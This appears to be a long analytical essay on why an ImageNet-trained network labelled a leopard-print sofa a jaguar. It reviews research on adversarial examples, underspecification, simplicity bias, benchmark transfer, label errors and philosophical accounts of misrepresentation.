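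Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the small changes carried traces of patterns that people recognise. He trained a very simple classifier on the altered images, using only ten features he could show to be robust. With random targets, it scored 23.5 per cent on CIFAR-10's real test images, so visible patterns could account for a good part of the original result. (Goh compares this with 88 per cent, but that is the figure for the reduced ImageNet; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3 per cent.) In the harder version, it scored 6.81 per cent, worse than guessing. He concluded that the result of the harder version holds, and that non-robust features plausibly account for most of its accuracy.

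Nakkiran accepted the result but denied that it covered all adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), he looked for changes that would fool one network while leaving ten others, trained for the same task, correct. With one common limit on the size of the change, his method fooled its target 98.6 per cent of the time. The same changes fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for the standard method. He then repeated the second experiment with his own images. A new network trained on them got 2.5 per cent of the real test images right, against 23.7 per cent with the standard method, so these changes exploited peculiarities of a single network and contained nothing useful about the classes.

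Nakkiran added an artificial task in which no fragile pattern is available. The images are all black or all white, with slight noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it had fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. The network then changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Useful patterns can't explain these errors, so "breaking down" seems the right description.

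Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the invisible changes were not needed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1 per cent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, and ran it over the training set. He kept only the 18,768 photographs it labelled wrongly, along with those wrong labels, without altering the images. A new network trained on these alone classified 49.7 per cent of the test images correctly. Wallace's explanation is that the first network's mistakes reveal what it has learned, so the second network partly copies the first. He considered the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues a special case of such copying.

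Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that copying useful features was exactly what they had proposed. If a half-trained network calls a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green, a second network can learn from that mistake that green suggests a frog, which helps it recognise real frogs. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images agree with the first network's answers too but teach a new network nothing useful, so copying alone can't be the explanation. I find no gap in that reply as far as it goes, because whatever the second network copied had to predict the labels of unaltered photographs.

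The same team claimed that fixing bugs would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because useful but fragile patterns would remain. They said they did not mean that bugs never cause adversarial examples, or that the dataset alone is responsible for them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts their claim. It concludes that the patterns are more than quirks of one training set, and that people may miss them only because human eyesight is less acute or because the patterns are spread thinly across the image.

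A later explanation comes closer to the LessWrong commenter's point about limited resources. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons, which is called superposition. This works well as long as few features are active at once, though activating one feature slightly activates the others that overlap with it. This interference is normally too small to matter, but an adversary can nudge many overlapping features together until the total is large enough to change the network's answer.

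Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. The rarer the features were, the more of them the networks packed in, and the easier the networks became to disrupt, apart from one dip. Training the networks to resist disruption reduced this packing, or superposition. In a real ImageNet network, they could observe only this second effect, and only through an indirect measure of superposition. They acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network, so they cannot estimate how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

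They explain the second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in the same terms, saying that the invisible changes activate mixtures of individually useful features, so a new network can learn from them. If they are right, fragility partly results from fitting many features into a small network, and removing it would reduce what the network can represent. The commenter needed a trade-off of this kind, but this one concerns tiny coordinated changes, not a sofa covered in rosettes.

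### Unequal penalties for unequal mistakes

The commenter also suspected that it would be fairly easy to replace the equal penalties for all mistakes with penalties closer to how people rank those mistakes.

Before 2012, according to Bertinetto and colleagues, the organisers of the ImageNet competition scored entries by the severity of their mistakes as well as the number. They dropped the severity score because it ranked the entries in the same order as the number of mistakes did. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so the severity of a mistake can be measured by how far up the hierarchy the right and wrong answers first share a category. A leopard and a jaguar share one a short way up, while a sofa and a jaguar share one only near the top. Bertinetto and colleagues found that later networks made far fewer mistakes on ImageNet, but that by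 this measure their mistakes were about as severe as before.

They tried two changes to the loss. The first splits the probability of a class into a chain of steps down the hierarchy. In a simplified hierarchy,

p(leopard) = p(animal) × p(big cat, given animal) × p(leopard, given big cat)

The standard loss, −ln p(leopard), is then the sum of one term for each step. The new loss multiplies each term by exp(−αh), where h is the depth of the step, so mistakes near the top add more to the loss than mistakes near the bottom. With α = 0.5, the three weights are about 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. If a network gives a leopard a probability of 0.1, the standard loss is 2.3 wherever the rest of the probability goes. The new loss is 0.51 if the rest goes to other big cats, and 1.40 if it goes to things that aren't animals.

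The second change alters the labels and keeps the same loss. Each label moves some of the probability from the correct class to its neighbours in the hierarchy, with closer neighbours getting more. The parameter β sets how quickly the amounts shrink with distance, so a low β spreads the probability more widely.

The table gives their test results on a version of ImageNet with 608 classes. Severity is the height of the shared category in a hierarchy 13 levels high, and a correct answer counts as zero.

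| Training | Wrong answers | Mean severity of a mistake | Mean severity over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Weighted steps, α = 0.2 | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| Weighted steps, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Spread labels, β = 30 | 31.7% | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| Spread labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

The stronger settings made the typical mistake milder, but they produced so many more mistakes that the severity averaged over all images went up. On a second collection, of 1,010 kinds of living thing, weaker settings reduced severity slightly compared with the standard loss, without lowering accuracy. With α = 0.1, mean severity fell from 2.43 to 2.33 while the error rate stayed at 44.0 per cent. With α = 0.5, severity fell to 2.16, but the error rate rose to 52.1 per cent. The commenter was too optimistic about how easy it would be to improve the penalties.

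Changing the penalties would also help less with the sofa than it might seem. If the penalty for confusing an animal with furniture were ten times as large in the 10,000-image example, a program that can detect only spots should still answer "leopard", because the penalty for calling 990 leopards sofas would grow just as much. Training would more strongly favour using shape in a program that can detect it, since the ten mistakes would count as much as a hundred ordinary ones. But if the training set contains no leopard-print sofas, neither the spot rule nor the shape rule incurs the higher penalty, and they score equally, as before.

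## The view that training leaves the answer open

If the spot rule and the shape rule achieve the same training loss because the training set contains no leopard-print sofas, the claim that CaffeNet was correctly optimised for a different target is too strong. Something other than the loss must have determined how the network classified the sofa, and another network trained in the same way on the same photographs might have classified it as a couch.

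### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this condition underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A pipeline is the whole procedure that turns training data into a finished classifier. It is underspecified if it could return many classifiers with about the same expected risk, which means an ordinary benchmark cannot tell them apart.

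Underspecification differs from a failure caused by relying on a feature that improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink carried information about the diagnosis, so the most accurate classifier for those pictures had to use it, and repeating the training should produce the same fault. An underspecified pipeline can produce a different fault each time, so repeating the training is a way to tell the two situations apart.

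D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two settings fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at once under the first setting, and about 4.5 per cent under the second. When they fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting program started.

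*Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proves a related limit that applies to every learning algorithm. In outline, the proof uses two possible worlds that supply identical training data. When conditions change, one cue still matches the label 90 per cent of the time in the first world, and a different cue does in the second. Because the training data are the same in both worlds, any algorithm will do no better than guessing under some change of conditions, even though a rule that is right 90 per cent of the time exists. A person who looks at the sofa knows that upholstery comes in any pattern and that couches keep their shape, but a collection of photographs without patterned couches need not contain that information.

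### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

These arguments show that training can leave an answer open. To test whether it does in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the network's initial settings. The researchers also took 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images, and trained them further on ImageNet, varying only the random parts of that last stage.

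They then tested both groups on ImageNet photographs that software had degraded to the test's maximum severity, and on ObjectNet's photographs of household objects at odd angles. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
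| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores were more than twenty times as spread out on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images also gave little indication of how it would do on degraded ones, so the benchmark left performance on degraded images open. Using the larger network, trained on far more data, did not remove the problem.

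The seed still explains only a small part of the failure. All the ResNet-50 copies did badly on pixelated images, with a spread of 2.4 points compared with a fall of 56. Most of that fall must come from the design, training data and training method the copies shared.

Networks with similar overall accuracy can also differ in how much they rely on a particular cue. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch, then trained each one further 20 times, with different seeds, to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The experimenters then tested, for many professions, whether each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The models' gender associations correlated with the actual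 share of women in each job, but the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, so they differed a good deal in how much they used a stereotype. If reliance on fur patterns varies in the same way, some copies of CaffeNet would be much more likely than others to classify the sofa as a cat.

### Simple cues

Experiments on artificial data show a strong pattern in which of several tied rules a network learns. If seeds alone decided, networks would rely on spots in some runs and on shape in others, with no pattern. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a cue is by the number of cuts needed to separate two classes with it. One cut is enough if all the positive examples have high values and all the negative ones have low values, while two classes that alternate in five bands take four.

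They built data in which one cue needed a single cut and dozens of others needed four, and any one cue was enough for a perfect score. After training, they shuffled a cue's values among the examples so that it carried no information, then measured how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Shuffling the simple cue lowered the result from 1 to 0.5, while shuffling all the complex cues at once left it at 1, even when there were 249 of them, so the networks were using only the simple cue.

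The networks relied on the simple cue even though they had the capacity to learn the complex ones. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple cue, networks of the same design learned the complex ones and classified everything correctly. They found the same reliance with composite pictures that had a handwritten digit above a photograph, where a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4 per cent of the time when it had only the photographs.

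In another version, the simple cue was right only 95 per cent of the time, while each complex cue was always right. The networks still used the simple cue and scored about 95 per cent on new examples, and an extensive search through the training settings did not help. This is a problem for the view that a network's mistakes show what it was optimised for, because these networks made avoidable errors on the same population they had trained on.

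Shah and colleagues' results also count against a strong version of the view that training leaves the answer open. The loss was the same whichever of the tied cues a network used, but the training method repeatedly produced networks that relied on the same ones. Even averaging several independently trained networks produced a classifier that did not use the complex cues.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that misleading cues in real images tend to be the simple ones. They illustrate this with a classifier that separates white swans from bears by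 colour and fails on polar bears. A leopard's coat is plausibly simpler than a couch's outline, since a few rosettes anywhere in the picture are enough to recognise it, but these experiments did not measure that.

### Availability against predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a cue's predictivity, or how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. A cue may be more available because it is large or appears many times, for example. They generated data with two cues, a core cue that was right 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that was usually less reliable. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the input.

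They compared each trained network with the Bayes-optimal classifier for the same data. First they presented 900 combinations of the two cues and measured reliance, which is how closely the answers followed the shortcut minus how closely they followed the core cue. The shortcut bias is then

bias = reliance(network) − reliance(Bayes-optimal classifier)

and lies between −1 and +1. The subtraction is necessary because even the best possible classifier may make some use of a weaker cue. With cues that are right 90 and 85 per cent of the time, and correlated as they were in this experiment, it gives the core cue about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut.

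The networks departed from that standard, sometimes by a lot. In one example that Hermann and colleagues plot, the bias was 0.53, more than half the distance from optimal behaviour to the top of the scale. When the two cues were equally reliable, networks relied more on the more available one, and when the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even though that cue was less reliable. The bias was larger in deeper networks and very small in linear models, which only add up weighted inputs.

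In a simplified theory of very wide networks with one hidden layer, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a × μ, where a is the cue's availability and μ measures how far apart the two classes lie on it. A cue that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.04. The less reliable cue therefore has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as available as the other. The theory depends on several approximations, so this threshold is only a rough guide to real networks.

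Hermann and colleagues also tested the idea on pictures. In one experiment, a circle and a square each indicated the class by their colour, and a ResNet-18 relied too much on whichever was larger. In another, the task was to classify birds against various backgrounds. As the background predicted the label more reliably in training, accuracy dropped sharply on test pictures where bird and background disagreed, much more than it would for a Bayes-optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background, or removing the background's colour restored some of the accuracy.

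Upholstery covers most of a sofa, and would have covered even more of the close crops that Khurshudov's script produced. If size matters in CaffeNet as it did in these experiments, the print had an advantage unrelated to how well it predicts the class. A defender could reply that ease of learning is part of what training optimises, but that would make the "target" whatever the network ends up doing, so no mistake could count as a failure to reach it.

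### Benchmark scores that carry over

We can often learn a great deal from a network's benchmark score about how it will perform elsewhere, which we wouldn't expect if training left its behaviour on unfamiliar pictures completely open. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, gave workers on Mechanical Turk a similar task, and chose 10,000 images.

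Every network they tried did worse, by 11 to 14 points for most. AlexNet, which CaffeNet closely copies, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent, and the best network fell from 82.9 to 72.2. Yet the order hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both lists. A straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

If researchers had tuned their networks to the old test images over the years, later networks would have gained less on the new ones, so the slope is evidence against such tuning. Recht and colleagues instead attribute the drop to small differences in which images the workers selected. In a second version of the test, they kept only the images that workers had selected most often, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. The choice of selection rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, though every image was correctly labelled and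 came from the same pool. Scores can therefore be sensitive to the test set while the ranking of networks stays steady.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity more widely, using more than 3,000 trained models. These ranged from modern networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by its similarity to stored examples. For each pair of test sets, they plotted accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on shifted data, on a scale that stretches out the values near 0 and 100 per cent. A straight line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation among 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and for 98.4 per cent in a task with satellite images from later years. In the datasets where they checked, changing the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line.

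*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses this regularity to judge robustness differently. It defines a model's effective robustness as its accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy the line predicts from its score on the original test. By the line from Recht and colleagues, a network that scores 75 per cent on the original test should score about 63 per cent on the new one. If it scores 66 per cent, its effective robustness is 3 points.

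A training method can raise effective robustness and still be useless. Suppose it lowers a network's accuracy from 75 to 70 per cent on the ordinary test and from 63 to 60 per cent on the shifted one. The line predicts a shifted accuracy of 57.5 per cent for a network that scores 70 on the ordinary test, so effective robustness is now 2.5 points, even though the network does worse on both tests. The same paper therefore also reports relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes, which in this example is a fall of 3 points. Few of the paper's 204 models did well on both measures, and none had large values for both.

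### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. For networks trained to find tumours in tissue samples, there was no clear trend between accuracy at the hospitals used in training and accuracy at a new one. Networks with 95 per cent accuracy at the training hospitals scored between 95 per cent and about 50 per cent at the new one, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Averaging each design over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The linear relationship also did not hold for small photographs with random noise added to every pixel.

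Their mathematical account of the line assumes that the shift does not depend on the classifiers being tested. If somebody who knows the classifiers chooses the shift, those with equal scores on ordinary images can score differently on the shifted ones. The sofa is closer to that case than to the rebuilt ImageNet, because Khurshudov picked it after reasoning about which cue such a network would use. A steady trend over ordinary Flickr photographs is therefore weak evidence about how classifiers will do on pictures chosen to set one cue against another.

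Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can do worse on shifted data, reversing the usual trend. Wrong labels in the training set, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this.

In speech recognition, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six training runs with different seeds. Their word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on familiar recordings and up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection. The second collection was harder, which explains part of the wider gap, but the paper attributes most of it to the change of source. The pattern also appeared, less strongly, in a model with a decoder four times as large.

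*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested whether a random seed that gives good results on one test set also gives good results on another. It counted the pictures for which software could prove that no change below a certain size would alter the network's answer. The correlation between results on different test sets was at least 96.6 per cent for handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1 per cent for images of frost on Mars. Choosing the best of several training runs is therefore a reliable remedy for some tasks but not others.

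### Average scores and single pictures

The line describes average accuracy, but the sofa is one picture, and models with similar accuracy can label the same picture differently. In D'Amour and colleagues' tests on ObjectNet, the 50 copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, yet two copies gave different labels to 50.9 per cent of the pictures on average. They differed on 24.5 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same classes. For BiT, the figures were 25.3 per cent on ObjectNet and 9.4 per cent on ImageNet.

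Recht and colleagues illustrate the straight-line relationship between scores on two test sets with a model that also shows how equally skilled networks can differ on individual images. Each network has a skill level s, each image has a difficulty t, and the network labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. If difficulties also follow a bell curve, the scores fall on a line. But when an image's difficulty equals the skill of two networks, each has only an even chance of labeling it correctly. If their chances are independent, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them will be right. The average scores are still predictable because such differences cancel out over thousands of images.

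The model also assigns each image a single difficulty for all networks, which is doubtful for the sofa. A leopard-print sofa is easy for a network that classifies by shape and hard for one that classifies by print, even if the two have the same benchmark score.

Still, the copies of ResNet-50 trained with different seeds shared many of their mistakes on ObjectNet. They agreed on 49.1 per cent of the pictures, and both can have been right on at most 25.9 per cent, so they gave the same wrong label on at least 23 per cent. Coincidence cannot explain that much overlap when there are so many labels to choose from.

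The sofa error may be one of these shared mistakes. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) distinguishes misleading cues that point to exactly one wrong class, as the sea points to "ship", from weaker cues that are associated with several classes. Combining the answers of several networks helps mainly with the weaker cues, where the networks make different errors. Leopard print is associated with three ImageNet classes, but all three are big cats. Networks that relied on the print could choose different species and still all classify the sofa as an animal.

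Retraining CaffeNet from different random seeds would test whether the copies disagree about the photograph. Two Caffe-based tools disagreed about it in 2015, but they may have prepared the photograph differently, so this doesn't settle the question. If nearly every copy labeled a properly prepared picture a cat, the seed would not have decided the label, even though the loss allowed other answers. If the copies split substantially, the label would depend partly on chance.

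## Which standard makes the answer wrong

Retraining CaffeNet might show why it called the sofa a jaguar, but it would not show that "jaguar" was the wrong answer. Whether it was wrong depends on the standard we compare it with. People who argue about the sofa use at least four, often without naming them: the rule ImageNet's builders used to label pictures, the loss that training reduced, the job somebody wanted the classifier to do, and the category the network had actually learned.

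### The labelling rule

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's pictures got their labels. ImageNet's builders searched the web for each class by its name and synonyms, and also with the name of the broader category added, as in "whippet dog" for "whippet". The class they had searched for became each picture's proposed label. Workers then read a description of that class and selected, from a grid of pictures, every one that contained an object of that kind, even if the picture was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. A picture entered the collection if a convincing majority selected it. The workers never chose between classes and didn't know what the other classes were.

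Suppose the leopard-print sofa had turned up in one of these searches. If the search was for jaguars, the workers deciding whether the picture contained one would presumably have left it unselected. If the search was for couches, they would have selected it. If there was a lamp beside the sofa, the picture might also have entered under "table lamp". It is hard to see how it could have been labeled "jaguar".

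This reasoning needs a class for couches. The nearest is "studio couch, day bed", which in ordinary English means a couch that doubles as a bed. In practice people seem to use the label more loosely. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had people relabel the validation images, and the new labels for a picture of a computer desk include "studio couch". The labelers probably didn't check whether the couch folded out. If the label is read strictly, "jaguar" is still wrong, but a plain sofa belongs to no class and the network had no right answer available.

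ImageNet's official list, *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)*, also has a "fur coat" class, so a leopard's pelt made into a coat counts as clothing. The sofa answer is wrong by the benchmark's own rule, even if such pictures add little to the average loss.

### Errors in the labels

ImageNet's labels contain many mistakes, and a defender might reply that they are too unreliable to serve as a standard. Tsipras and colleagues checked 10,000 of the validation images and found that more than a fifth showed objects from at least two classes. In 650 of those 2,156 images, most people picked a main object other than the one in the official label. When the researchers repeated the original task, asking about one class at a time, people accepted another class at least as often as the official one for nearly 40 per cent of the images.

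Beyer and colleagues took candidate labels from several networks and showed people up to eight at once. This exposed mistakes that the original workers could hardly have noticed. An image labelled "quill" showed a feather boa, and one labelled "passenger car" showed a school bus. Of the 50,000 validation images, 3,163 ended up with no acceptable label. According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers chose the classes so that none was a subcategory of another. The list still has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which nobody can tell apart. When one of the best recent networks disagreed with the official label and people in Beyer's study accepted only one of the two answers, they accepted the network's more often.

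The latest audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), is harsher. The researchers trained seven annotators and let them consult predictions from other models. They judge about 12 per cent of the validation labels to be wrong, and they find objects from several classes in 33.3 per cent of the pictures and no listed class in 3.8 per cent. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake, and they traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The annotators weren't wildlife experts and the checking isn't finished, so these figures may shift a little.

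None of this does much to justify the sofa answer, because the errors come mainly from similar species, duplicate classes and crowded pictures. Tsipras and colleagues sorted the classes into 11 broad groups and compared which groups a ResNet-50 and people confused. Both often confused certain groups that have little in common, and these tended to be groups whose objects appear together in photographs. A network that gives an absurd answer may therefore be naming a second object in the picture, but there was no jaguar on Khurshudov's sofa.

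The audits do matter for the evidence that classifiers break down, because the special test sets have label errors too. To estimate how many, Volkov and colleagues took two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and kept only the pictures for which both gave the same class. Among these, the shared answer contradicted the corrected label for 2.6 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures from comparable classes, and contradicted the label for 14.8 per cent of ImageNet-A pictures. From the difference, they infer at least 433 wrong labels among ImageNet-A's 7,500 pictures. The same method gives at least 436 among 18,574 ObjectNet pictures.

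The inference assumes that the two models are as reliable on the new pictures as on the old ones. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, since its makers chose pictures that networks get wrong, and the two models may share some of those mistakes. The ObjectNet estimate is less open to this problem. It amounts to about 2 per cent of the pictures, far too few to explain the large drops in accuracy on ObjectNet.

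### The training loss

The loss on a picture measures how far the network's answer is from the picture's label, so nobody can compute it until someone has labelled the picture. Training would penalise the answer Khurshudov got, "jaguar", if someone had labelled the sofa "couch", and reward it if someone had labelled the sofa "jaguar". So the loss can't establish on its own that the answer is wrong, and neither can expected risk.

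Sometimes the target a classifier is trained on differs from what people see. Beyer and colleagues found this in the class "desktop computer". Pictures of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, each of which is an ImageNet class. A program that recognised everything in the picture and named one of the valid classes at random would match the official label only 29.9 per cent of the time. A network called Noisy Student matched it 71.1 per cent of the time. It had apparently picked up hints about which object the dataset's builders had been searching for, which even a person with perfect eyesight would have no reason to know.

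Tsipras and colleagues describe a similar case with the pickelhaube, the spiked German helmet. People consider the military uniform to be the main object in many pictures labelled "pickelhaube", yet networks still tend to predict "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that a network can learn that uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while the helmet rarely appears in pictures labelled "military uniform".

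"Optimised for a different target" describes both cases well, because the labels reward an answer that people looking at the picture would not choose. The phrase fits the sofa poorly, because ImageNet's labelling rule and human judgement lead to the same answer there, and the network gave a different one.

### The user's purpose

Complaints about the sofa error are often about robustness, but calling a classifier robust means little without saying what should stay the same and what may change. Robustness can be defined as the relative stability of a target when someone intervenes on a modifier. The target might be the predicted class of a single picture, the accuracy over a test set, or an explanation of the classifier's answer. The modifier might be the lighting, the hospital that took the scan, or the sofa's upholstery.

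For a furniture shop, the target is the label "couch" and the modifier is the fabric. Suppose the shop photographs 100 couches in plain cloth and again in leopard print. If the classifier recognises 90 of them in plain cloth but only 30 in leopard print, it is not robust enough for that shop. A biologist with automatic cameras in a forest needs the label "jaguar" to stay correct when pose, distance and foliage change. A classifier that relies on rosettes might be very robust for the biologist, since the coat stays visible when the outline doesn't, and the cameras won't photograph any leopard-print furniture. A fabric designer who wants to find everything with a big cat's pattern would want the sofa included, although "jaguar" is an odd label for that category.

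Khurshudov's test doesn't fully meet this definition because it didn't include the same sofa in plain cloth for comparison. ImageIdentify's failure comes closer because other users tried the picture upright, but the modifier there was the angle, not the fabric.

A program can also be stable and wrong. If it answers "jaguar" to every picture, its answer stays the same whatever the upholstery. The furniture shop needs answers that are correct and stay correct when the upholstery changes, which again raises the question of who decides what is correct.

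CaffeNet had no stated use, but the competition behind its training data did. Russakovsky and colleagues describe the goal as estimating what photographs contain so that people can retrieve and annotate them automatically. Someone who searched a photo library for jaguars and got a sofa would count that as a failure. Anyone who defends the answer by appeal to a purpose therefore has to name a different one, such as the fabric designer's, and show that somebody had it.

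### The category the network learned

A more radical defence is that the network never had our category. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about a similar case, in which a frog snaps at both passing flies and small dark pellets. The frog may be mistaking the pellets for flies, or it may be correctly detecting small dark moving things, some of which happen to be pellets. If a state in the frog's brain means whatever sets it off, then it means "fly or pellet", and the frog can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in "fly or pellet".

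Suppose, similarly, that CaffeNet had labeled the sofa "leopard". The label would be wrong if CaffeNet's category is leopards, but right if its category is "leopard or leopard-patterned".

Training can easily produce the wider category. Jensen and Altschul (2015), in *Two perils of binary categorization*, argue that an animal rewarded for sorting pictures into two categories only needs to find some difference between them. They call the result a "tailor-made classifier". They also apply the idea to a computer program that sorts photographs by low-level visual features and is not a neural network. They trained it on the two largest categories in a collection, then on three, and so on up to ten. With three categories, it classified 90 per cent of miscellaneous background pictures correctly, largely by process of elimination. Its accuracy on these pictures fell steadily as they added categories.

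They advise training on more categories at once, but another of their results suggests that this has limits. Leopards were among the few categories the program still classified correctly more than 85 per cent of the time. Perhaps nothing else in the ten categories looked like a leopard's coat, so a simple cue was still enough to identify leopards. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but apart from "fur coat" it is hard to find one that would force a network to distinguish leopards from leopard print.

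Four philosophers have given well-known answers to the disjunction problem. They were writing about animals and people, so the verdicts below on the sofa are extrapolations from their views.

Jerry Fodor's test for error is whether one cause of a thought depends on another. On a dark night a horse may cause someone to think "cow", but only because cows cause that thought, and cows would still cause it if horses stopped. The thought therefore means "cow", and applying it to the horse is a mistake. The test seems to favour the wider category for the frog, which snaps at flies only because they are small, dark and moving. If CaffeNet recognises leopards by their coats alone, it likewise detects the pattern, and its response to the sofa is not a mistake. If it also uses heads and legs, so that it would still recognise leopards after losing its response to printed fabric, its response to the sofa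 looks more like the mistake about the horse. On Fodor's test, whether the network has made an error depends on facts about it that experiments could discover.

Fred Dretske initially suggested that a learning period fixes a word's meaning. While a child learns the word, a teacher makes sure that the child applies it to the right things, and later uses can then be mistakes. This closely resembles the division between training and deployment. A well-known weakness of the account is that a learner shown a leopard-print sofa during training would have called that a leopard too, so the signal was never tied to leopards alone. Dretske later appealed to what a signal has the function of indicating, and argued that a creature with several independent ways of detecting something has a better claim to represent the thing itself. A classifier that could recognise a leopard from its face, its gait or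 its outline would qualify more easily than one that relied on a single cue.

Ruth Millikan argues that a signal's meaning depends on how the rest of the system uses it. The frog's stomach benefits only if the thing it swallows is food, so the signal means food, and the pellet is a mistake. Similarly, if a classifier's label is useful to its users only when the picture contains an actual leopard, the label means "leopard" and the sofa is an error. The label's meaning then depends on the user's purpose, so the verdict might be different for the fabric designer.

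Karen Neander looked instead at what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to, which is small, dark, moving things. On her account, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is seeing correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. The closest equivalent in CaffeNet is a filter that training adjusted until it responded to rosettes. Such a filter works properly when it responds to rosettes on a sofa. But Neander's account is mainly about perception, so it fits the network's inner layers better than its final classification.

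The printed class also differs from anything in a frog because people fixed its meaning by convention, whatever goes on inside the network. CaffeNet's output was the number 290, which stands for the jaguar only because people sorted the classes by an identification code and started counting at 0. In the files that competitors submit for testing, as Hugging Face notes, the count starts at 1, so the same number can stand for a different class. Someone who says that CaffeNet "really" detected a pattern may be right about its inner layers, but the label it printed is still false of the sofa.

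### Appearance and artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner connects networks with an older puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some date or blue after it. Every emerald found before that date supports "emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "emeralds are green", so the evidence alone can't explain why we expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had given people a sense of which things are alike. A network has no such history, and "leopard or leopard-patterned" fits a training set without leopard-print objects as well as "leopard" does. Buckner himself applies the puzzle to the invisible patterns behind adversarial examples, not to the sofa.

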